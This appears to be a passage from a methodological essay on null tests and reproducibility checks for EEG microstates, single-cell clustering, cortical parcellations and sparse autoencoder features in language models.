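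### What each method assumes in advance

The table lists the main assumptions and the findings that follow from them whatever the data. An assumption may well be true, but the findings in the last column are not evidence for it. The data still determine which maps, genes, borders and directions the methods produce.

| Method | Assumption | Guaranteed finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microstates | One map accounts for each moment | Every moment has exactly one state, and states change abruptly |
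| Microstates | Nearby moments tend to share a state | Fewer very short states and a longer average duration |
| Cell types | Each cell belongs to one cluster | A definite list of types with no cells in between |
| Cell types | Types differ by at least a set amount | Genes that distinguish every pair of types |
| Parcels | Neighbouring points tend to belong together | Smooth borders and few stray points |
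| Parcels | A parcel stays in one part of the cortex | Compact parcels, even where distant areas have similar profiles |
| SAEs | Few features are active at once | Sparse activity, with at most k active features per token under TopK |
| SAEs | Concepts are directions that add together | A reconstruction made of separate features, each with its own strength |

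## Running the method on data whose true units are known

An analyst can find out how much of a result comes from the method by running it on data with known contents. If the data contain no units, any unit the method finds is an artifact. The analyst can also plant units in the data and count how many the method finds.

The version without units, called a null test, has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that people treat as evidence for the units, such as explained variance or average duration.
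2. Build many sets of null data, which lack the units but keep simpler properties of the real data.
3. Run the whole method on each set, with the same settings as on the real data.
4. Compare the real value of the statistic with the null values.

For example, k-means kept about 94% of the variance when it divided points spread evenly from 0 to 1 into quarters. If the points had instead lain in four clumps around the same centres, each 0.05 wide, it would have kept 99.7%. A score as high as 94% therefore doesn't show that the points form clumps.

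The hard part is deciding which properties of the real data the null data should keep. If they keep too few, the real data will differ from them for reasons unrelated to units. If they keep so many that they still contain the units, the test will show no difference even when the units are real.

### Surrogates for brain recordings

Null data for EEG should have the same rhythms as the real recording and the same relations between electrodes, but no switching between states. The usual recipe comes from Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a recording as a sum of waves. The wave at frequency f has an amplitude A(f) and a phase φ(f), its position in its cycle when the recording starts. To make a surrogate, the analyst does the following:

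1. Take the Fourier transform of every channel.
2. For each frequency, draw one random angle between 0° and 360° and add it to the phase of that frequency in every channel.
3. Transform the channels back into voltages over time.

The amplitudes do not change, so each channel keeps its power spectrum and therefore its autocorrelation, which measures how closely the signal resembles itself a moment later. The correlations between channels j and k, at any time lag, depend only on

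Aⱼ(f) Aₖ(f) exp( i[φₖ(f) − φⱼ(f)] )

and this contains the difference between the two phases, not the phases themselves. Suppose the 10 Hz waves at two electrodes have phases of 20° and 50°. Adding 200° to both gives 220° and 250°, which are still 30° apart. If the analyst drew a separate angle for each electrode, the relation would disappear, and so would the scalp maps.

Randomizing the phases removes any alignment between different frequencies. This removes sudden jumps, which need waves of many frequencies to line up at one moment. The surrogate then behaves like the output of a linear process driven by Gaussian noise. The rules of such a process stay the same throughout, so it never switches from one state to another.

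Prichard and Theiler tried the method on EEG from a volunteer resting with closed eyes. They estimated the complexity of the signal from up to 16 channels and compared it with 39 surrogates. A real value outside the range of all 39 has a two-sided p-value of 2/40, or 0.05. The real EEG fell outside that range when they used only a few channels, but it differed from some surrogates by only a few percent. They called the difference significant but not substantial. EEG is therefore not exactly linear, but a linear description comes close. With a long enough recording, the test could reject the null for a difference too small to matter.

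### States in white noise

*On the danger of detecting network states in white noise* (Hlinka and Hadrava, 2015) tested a report that the resting brain switches between patterns of synchrony, each lasting around 100 milliseconds. The original researchers had filtered the EEG into frequency bands, calculated how strongly every pair of electrodes was synchronised at each moment, and clustered moments with similar values. They counted a run of moments in the same cluster as one state. They had not compared the result with null data.

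Hlinka and Hadrava built a similar pipeline and ran it on 100 artificial five-second recordings of white noise, each with 20 channels, in which every value was independent of every other. The pipeline returned states lasting tens to hundreds of milliseconds, close to the published durations. The differences between frequency bands also matched, with states lasting longer in the slow theta band than in the faster beta band.

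Filtering can explain this, because the strength of a signal confined to a band B hertz wide changes over roughly 1/B seconds. Noise filtered to 4–8 Hz therefore changes over about a quarter of a second. The sliding windows used to measure synchrony add more smoothing. White noise did not reproduce the spatial patterns in the original study, because its channels were unrelated. When Hlinka and Hadrava used phase-randomised surrogates of real EEG instead, the durations hardly changed, but the spatial patterns became patchy and looked more like the published ones.

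Hlinka and Hadrava used ordinary k-means instead of the original clustering algorithm, because its published description lacked the detail they needed to copy it. The states came from synchrony between electrodes, not from scalp maps, so the result does not apply directly to microstates A to D.

Hlinka and another colleague later ran the test on microstates themselves, using a large set of EEG recordings and several clustering algorithms. Phase-randomised surrogates produced microstates with largely the same properties as the real recordings. The two researchers also fitted a vector autoregressive model, which predicts the voltages at each moment from the preceding ones:

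xₜ = A₁xₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here xₜ is the list of voltages at moment t, eₜ is random noise, and the matrices A₁ to Aₚ never change. Data generated from this model gave microstates very similar to those found in real recordings, although the model has no states to switch between.

This weakens the psychiatric use of microstates. If correlations largely determine how long microstates last, a difference in duration between patients and healthy people may indirectly reflect a difference in rhythm. A single 10 Hz rhythm has a GFP peak every 50 milliseconds, because the field is strongest twice in each cycle. If the rhythm slowed to 9 Hz, the peaks would be about 56 milliseconds apart. A label that lasted for two peaks in both cases would last 11% longer, with no change in any switching process. Researchers who report a difference in duration should therefore check whether the power spectrum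 already accounts for it.

A defender of microstates can reply that units which follow from correlations may still be real. The harmonics of a guitar string follow from a linear equation and would all be present in a phase-randomised copy of its sound, but they are still real vibrations of the string. Similarly, map A might come from a group of neurons with a strong rhythm and a fixed position. That group would contribute to the correlations between electrodes, so its map would survive in the surrogate.

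I find this reply convincing for the maps but not for the switching.

The surrogates keep whatever produces the maps, so they cannot be used to test whether the maps have sources in the brain. They lack abrupt transitions, yet the usual microstate statistics barely change. Those statistics are therefore poor evidence that the brain jumps between discrete states, though this does not disprove that such states exist, as Hlinka and Hadrava say of their own result.

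Some brain-state methods have done better. *LSD alters dynamic integration and segregation in the human brain* cites earlier work in which resting fMRI scans fluctuated between states of more integrated and more separate brain networks more often than a stationary null model did. For its own scans, the study also used autoregressive null data, but it fitted a separate model to each pair of brain regions because a single model of all regions would have taken too much computation. Such null data do not keep the coordination among many pairs that a single linear process would produce, so a real scan could differ from them without switching between states.

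### A recording without a brain

Surrogate data made from a contaminated recording contain the same contamination, so comparing the two will not reveal an artifact of the instrument. In *Vertical topography in EEG microstates*, Jordánek, Lamoš and Mareček instead used a phantom, a sphere of salt solution wrapped in wet fabric, as a physical null. They put an EEG cap on it and ran the usual microstate analysis.

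They were investigating a map that some studies report alongside A to D, in which a straight line from the nose to the back of the head divides positive from negative voltages. They found it in 92% of 77 people whose EEG they recorded inside an MRI scanner, where it explained 13.5% of the variance. When they recorded the same people in a shielded cabin, the map appeared in about half of them, and only when they asked for six group maps instead of the optimal four.

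The phantom in the scanner also produced the vertical map. Six maps explained 96.8% of the variance in its recording, compared with about 86% in the people, and one vertical map alone explained 55.4%. Maps can therefore explain most of the variance in a recording that contains no brain activity. In the shielded cabin, the vertical map disappeared from the phantom's recording, and 99% of moments stayed unlabelled because their correlation with every map was below 0.5. An analysis that forced a label onto every moment would have hidden how poorly the maps matched the recording.

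Jordánek and colleagues then looked for the cause, which is probably tiny movements of the cap's wires in the scanner's magnetic field. Switching the scanner's cooling pump, ventilation and imaging sequence on or off made no difference. During a scanner upgrade, they recorded from the phantom while the magnetic field fell to zero over two hours, and the variance explained by the vertical map fell with it. That variance rose sharply when a technician touched the machine. In human recordings, the map accounted for more of the recording in people who moved more, and before smoothing, its dividing line followed the zigzag route of the wires.

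The phantom shows that the scanner and cap can produce this map without a brain, but not that they always do. Jordánek and colleagues do not rule out that the map is partly physiological, particularly in the cabin recordings. The artifact also reduces the time assigned to the other microstates, because a moment labelled with the vertical map cannot also be labelled with one of them.

### Why almost any patch of cortex looks uniform

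Researchers often judge a brain parcel by how similar the activity is throughout it. But nearby points on the cortex have similar activity anyway, partly because scanning and processing blur the data, so almost any unbroken patch looks fairly uniform. Zhi, King and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient* that even random parcellations score highly when researchers simply compare similarity within parcels with similarity between them.

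Suppose six points lie in a row and the correlation between any two depends only on the distance between them: 0.8 for neighbours, 0.6 at two steps, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The row has no border. If an analyst cuts it in the middle, the average correlation is 0.73 within the two halves and 0.40 between them. The halves look like two distinct areas because points in the same half are, on average, closer together than points in different halves.

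Zhi and colleagues' distance-controlled boundary coefficient removes this advantage by comparing only pairs that are equally far apart. *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets* describes the calculation. The analyst sorts all pairs of points into bins by distance and, in each bin, subtracts the average between-parcel correlation from the average within-parcel correlation. The coefficient is the average of these differences, with more weight given to those measured more precisely. In the row of six points, neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 and points two steps apart have 0.6, whether or not the cut separates them, so the coefficient is zero. If a real border lowered every correlation across the cut by 0.2, the coefficient would be 0.2.

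Another approach is to move the parcels. *Functional parcellation of the neonatal brain* measured each parcel's homogeneity as the percentage of variation among its points' connectivity profiles that a single pattern could explain. Smaller parcels score higher on this measure, so a comparison with parcels of other sizes would be unfair. The researchers instead expanded the cortical surface into a sphere, rotated the whole parcellation at random 1,000 times, and measured homogeneity at each new position. The rotated parcels keep their sizes, shapes and arrangement but no longer follow the borders in the data. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* used the same null for individual babies and expressed the result as

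z = (H − mean of rotated H) / (standard deviation of rotated H)

where H is the average homogeneity of the parcels. If the real parcels averaged 70% and the rotated ones 66%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, z would be 4.

A high z means that the positions of the parcels matter, but it doesn't validate every border. If an analyst cut a uniform area in two at an arbitrary place, z could stay high, because both halves would still be uniform and rotated copies of the parcels would still do worse wherever they straddled real borders. The distance-controlled coefficient is better at catching such a cut, because correlations across the cut are as high as those within each half. Even so, an average over the whole brain can hide some false borders among many real ones.

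The rotation test also moves finished parcels without rerunning the parcellation method. Boundary detection puts parcels where profiles change slowly, and smooth noise contains such places by chance. Parcels fitted to smooth noise could therefore score higher than their own rotated copies on that noise. Scoring both on a separate scan removes this advantage, because borders that follow noise in one scan should not fit the noise in another.

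### Testing cell types on the cells that defined them

Using the same data to find units and to test them causes even more trouble with cell types, as the t of about 19 for the 200 cells from one bell curve showed. Setting aside half of the cells for the test does not help. If the analyst finds the cut with 200 cells and applies it to 200 new ones, it sorts the new cells by the same gene, so the two groups again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. It works better to assign each RNA molecule in each cell at random to one of two tables, cluster the cells using the first table and test for differences in the second. If the cells differ only through standard (Poisson) counting noise, the second table will show no difference between the clusters. If the cells vary along a gradient, both tables will reflect it, so the procedure removes clusters produced by noise but not those produced by dividing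 a continuum.

*Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (Grabski, Street and Irizarry, 2023) builds a null test into the clustering. The method arranges the cells in a tree and works down from the top. At each fork, it fits a statistical model of a single population to all the cells below, simulates new cells from the model, and splits the simulated cells in two in the same way. If the real branches are no further apart than the simulated ones, the method keeps the cells as one cluster. Otherwise, it accepts the split and tests the forks below. It also limits the chance of accepting any false split in the tree.

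In the example with 200 cells, simulated data would also give a t of about 19, so the split would fail the test. Grabski and colleagues' method can also test clusters from other algorithms and allow for differences between laboratory batches. When they applied it to published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellar cortex, they found several cases where analysts had split cells too finely. They also recovered cell types that experiments had already confirmed, which suggests that the test was not simply too strict.

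If a split passes the test, the null model of a single population is wrong, but there may still be only one population. When a bell curve is cut in half, the difference between the two halves' means accounts for 64% of the variance, compared with 75% for evenly spread points. If the null model assumes a bell curve, cells spread evenly along a gradient could therefore look significantly better separated than the simulated cells without forming two types.

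### Features from networks that learned nothing

For SAEs, a natural null is a language model with random weights, since it has learned no concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several randomised versions:

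- The model as it was before training began.
- The trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters or leaves the network.
- A control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it occurred, so that the input carried no information about the text.

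A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels with the test on highlighted words. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in small models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

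A random network can score well because it still gives each token its own pattern of activations. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on the word "bridge" and nowhere else, and labelling such a feature is easy. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activation was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the total activation. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as it should if later features are more abstract. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

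High entropy combined with a good label score suggests that a feature responds to many different words that have something in common. Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, because a feature that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy, as the meaningless control did.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the structure in random networks. Text may already be a sparse combination of components, which random weights would preserve. If an input x = Dz combines a few elements of a dictionary D, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z and a new dictionary WD. The network may also create sparsity itself. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse structure. They did not establish which effect matters more in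 language models.

If the first explanation is right, some features of a random network are real patterns in the text, though they reveal nothing about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. The average label score fails the null test, so a good label alone is very little evidence for a feature. Other evidence, such as the feature's effect on the model's output, still counts.

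### Planting the features

Testing whether an SAE misses features requires data whose true features are known, which random networks don't provide. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

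The measure of recovery was the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest feature in the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8.

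In a more realistic version, a few features were common and many were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activations here, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. A researcher comparing only explained variance would have seen no difference between the designs.

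A concept such as deception may be rare in the text used to train an SAE, so an auditor can't conclude from good reconstruction that the SAE has a feature for it.

The planted features were independent of each other, but real concepts often occur together, so Korznikov and colleagues also used a benchmark with correlated features. At the lower of two sparsity settings, the average similarity of the closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, so the ranking held. But recovery depends heavily on the settings. In a smaller artificial test by Heap and colleagues, a standard SAE recovered the planted features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range and the dictionary was large enough.

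Korznikov and colleagues built their data by adding sparse directions together, which is how an SAE assumes a language model's activations are built. A design that recovers the planted features well can find such features if they exist, but the test cannot show that real models contain them. Failure is more informative, because a design that misses features in data that fits its assumptions has no obvious reason to do better when those assumptions are only roughly true.

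### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.
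- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, normal training should beat all three clearly. In their summary, the restricted versions reached 0.87 on labelling against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing against 0.72. In the editing test, the researchers alter features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, and check that it still says people there speak French. The summary figures take the best restricted version for each score. The results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, are more mixed:

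| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen version matches normal training on causal editing, and it is the least random of the three. Its features must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees. After such a turn, a feature can have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features have a lot of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the allowed regions are still so small that the chance of a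 given true direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 features is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The features therefore cannot match the true directions closely, but they can turn partway towards them, which may be enough for a good score. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that baseline. At a later layer of the same model and in Llama 3 8B, even normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so there was little success for a random version to match.

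Normal SAEs scored significantly better than the restricted versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in 21 and on causal editing in 20, so training does help. But the gaps in concept detection are small, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because some of the tens of thousands of features will track any given concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on every score.

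### Fake copies of features

Chance matches also occur when researchers search a large dictionary for features related to a task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but contain no additional information about the task.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an SAE for the smallest Pythia model and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then had to predict whether each review was positive, using the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together. For each feature j, the test statistic is

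Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the weight that the classifier gives the feature and β̃ⱼ is the weight it gives the knockoff. For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W above t. The analyst chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

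so that, on average, no more than a tenth of the selected features should be false discoveries. This selected 129 features, which means that at most 11 could have had equally large negative values.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs imitating the features accurately. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, but Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%.

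The test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A feature that detects commas or place names should fail a test of relevance to film reviews, but it could still be a good feature. A feature that carries information about sentiment could also fail if another feature carried the same information, because the classifier might give the first one little weight. The 129 selected features have passed only a test of prediction, and the language model may not use them when it processes a review.

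## Repeating the analysis on new runs and new subjects

Tests on null data show whether a method can produce units when the data contain none. To find out whether particular units depend on the seed, the recording or the person, an analyst changes one of these, runs the method again and counts how many units reappear.

The number of units that recur when the analysis is repeated depends on how the analyst matches them. No two runs return exactly the same units, and the numbering is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another.

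### Matching rules

Researchers usually compare two SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and many count the features as the same if it is at least 0.7. This threshold is generous because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. A feature's matches in two other runs can therefore be at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.

The analyst also has to decide whether several features can have the same match. Suppose one run has features A and B, another has C and D, and the cosines are as follows:

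| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under a nearest-match rule, A and B both match C, so both count as having returned. A one-to-one rule pairs the features to get the highest total cosine, which matches A with C and B with D. B's cosine with D is 0.4, so B does not count as having returned. The one-to-one rule is stricter here because the second run has only one feature where the first has two. For SAEs, the choice of rule makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of matched features under the two rules overlapped by 98%.

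Some researchers also require the encoder weights to match, because two features with the same decoder direction can be active on different inputs.

### Chance levels

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The activations of the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.04. Choosing the nearest match from many directions raises the cosine expected by chance. Among 16,384 random directions, the highest cosine with a given direction averages about 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions almost never reach it.

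But this baseline is too weak, because learned directions are not spread evenly through the space. Activations often have a large average, and directions that include this average have high cosines with one another. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but after subtracting their average, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, ran k-means on activations from a language model and an image model. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 for the language model and 0.30 for the image model. When they subtracted the average activation first, both figures fell to about zero.

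Features from two SAEs can also match by chance if their directions lie in only a few dimensions. In a plane, a random direction has a one-in-four chance of lying within 46 degrees of a given one, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more. If two SAEs each place ten features at random in the same plane, a feature from one has about a 95% chance of matching at least one feature from the other that closely.

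A better baseline keeps the structure of a learned dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated a whole dictionary at random, which preserves the angles between its features but breaks any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair then reached 0.7. But the rotation also moves the dictionary away from any crowded region the two shared, so this baseline does not address the problem of the plane.

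Lim and colleagues therefore also compared when the features were active. Across a sample of text, the activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with no higher than 0.03 for the second-best match. Features placed at random in a common plane would not activate so consistently on the same words, so crowding probably doesn't explain most of these matches.

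### How many features return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched features between two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their features when each had 131,000 features and was trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42% when each had 32,000 and was trained on a small Pythia model.

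Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its closest match in another run had an alignment of only 0.10. A researcher with a single SAE therefore misses some features that are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

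Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. To measure how stable each feature in one SAE was, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The other 38% were in between, so a feature's absence from one other run is weak evidence of how stable it is.

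The 75% and the 30% measure nearly the same thing, since a mean reappearance of 75% implies that an average pair of SAEs has matches for 75% of features. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

- Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree.
- The Llama dictionaries were eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common.
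- Llama 3 8B is a much larger model than GPT-2, and the SAEs used activations from different kinds of places in the two networks.

Neither team's experiments show how much each difference contributes. A stability figure therefore means little without the matching rule, the dictionary size and the model.

Both teams kept the data in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues did the same, and warn that this makes the runs easier to match. The figures from these runs measure how much a feature depends on the SAE's starting weights, and they could be lower if the order or the text changed too.

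### What the unstable features do

Features that reappear in new runs might matter more to the language model than those that don't. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse it became. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened the reconstruction far more. When they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing the stable features also worsened its next-token predictions more.

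Stable and unstable features also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

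Both measures are averages over ordinary text. A feature that matters greatly in one document in a million would hardly affect either, so an auditor looking for rare behaviour should not discard a feature just because it is unstable.

Features can also change between runs while the subspace they span stays the same. Suppose a model represents a cyclical concept, such as the days of the week, on a circle in a plane. One SAE might have features in that plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might have them at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets span the same plane, but each feature in the first is 60 degrees from its closest counterparts in the second. That gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is too low to count as a match.

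Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. The subspaces therefore recurred even though the individual features did not. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable features still occupied about 60% of the available dimensions (more than 450 of 768), so knowing the subspace narrows down the possible features only a little.

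They also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a plane is enough to make them unstable, but some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

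When a feature doesn't reappear in a new run, the analyst should check whether its subspace reappears before calling the feature an artifact. If the subspace does reappear, the data contain some structure there, but the individual directions depend at least partly on the random seed. Anyone who steers a model with one of these directions is using one of many possible directions in that subspace.

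### Crowded neighbours and more data

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict each feature's stability from a single run. They trained SAEs on several small language models and calculated six statistics for each feature. The best predictor was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding distinguished a stable feature from an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature was active. All six statistics together reached 87%. These figures exclude features that returned in some runs but not in others, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

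Lim and colleagues had expected crowded features to be less stable, since an SAE could seemingly place its directions in more ways in a crowded region. The plane example suggests the same. They propose that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents with many features. The close agreement between matched activations supports this, because it suggests that each run finds the same individual features there and not just the same region. It is still unclear why features would be the same across runs in some crowded subspaces but vary in others.

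A feature may also fail to return because the SAE was trained on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched features was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality with 5 million, so an SAE can appear fully trained by its reconstruction score while most of its features are still changing.

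These comparisons were between amounts of data, not seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, independently started runs would probably agree less.

Training on more data reduces instability but does not eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

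### Whether matched features have the same effect

Even features with similar directions may not be interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the distance between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

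The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. As a control, Li shuffled the matches among features, and none of the shuffled pairs passed. The original matches therefore carry real information, but a high cosine did not guarantee that a pair would pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed.

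The reason is easiest to see at the layer where Li removed the features. The squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For two features of equal strength with a decoder cosine of 0.95, the difference is 0.20 if ρ is also 0.95, which is within the limit of 0.25. If ρ is 0.6, because the features are often active on different parts of the images, the difference is 0.86, which exceeds the limit.

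This formula also shows that the usual threshold is loose. Even if two features are active on exactly the same inputs, the difference is at least 1 − c², which is 0.51 at a cosine of 0.7. A difference of 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Later layers can change the result, but in Li's tests the calculation made at most 42 errors in 2,560 predictions of whether a pair would pass. A researcher who wants to apply a finding about one feature to its match in another SAE can therefore check the activations first, which takes little computation.

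### Stability from a shared start

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, seemed to solve the problem of unstable features. The method runs k-means on the activations to get a set of reference points, and requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of those points, with no negative weights. A relaxed version allows small departures from this average. In Fel and colleagues' comparisons, different runs of the method agreed with each other much more than different runs of a standard SAE did.

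Brzozowski and Chung noticed that every archetypal SAE run began with the same dictionary, because k-means produced the same reference points each time and each feature started at one of them. The distance between two runs was therefore zero before training. The standard SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung gave a standard SAE the same k-means start to separate the effect of the start from that of the blending rule. The table shows the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean better agreement.

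| Version | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, random starts | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Standard SAE, shared start | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The standard SAE with a shared start agreed best, so the blending rule did not cause the stability. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different starts on the language model. The distance to the nearest match fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 during training, while for standard SAEs it fell to about 0.17. The blending rule made the runs converge more slowly. The experiments covered one layer of one small language model and an image model that was given only pictures of rabbits, and the rule might do better with other settings.

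Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If it starts high and falls, the data are making the runs learn similar features. If it is zero from the beginning, the runs started with the same features, so their agreement doesn't test whether the data led them there.

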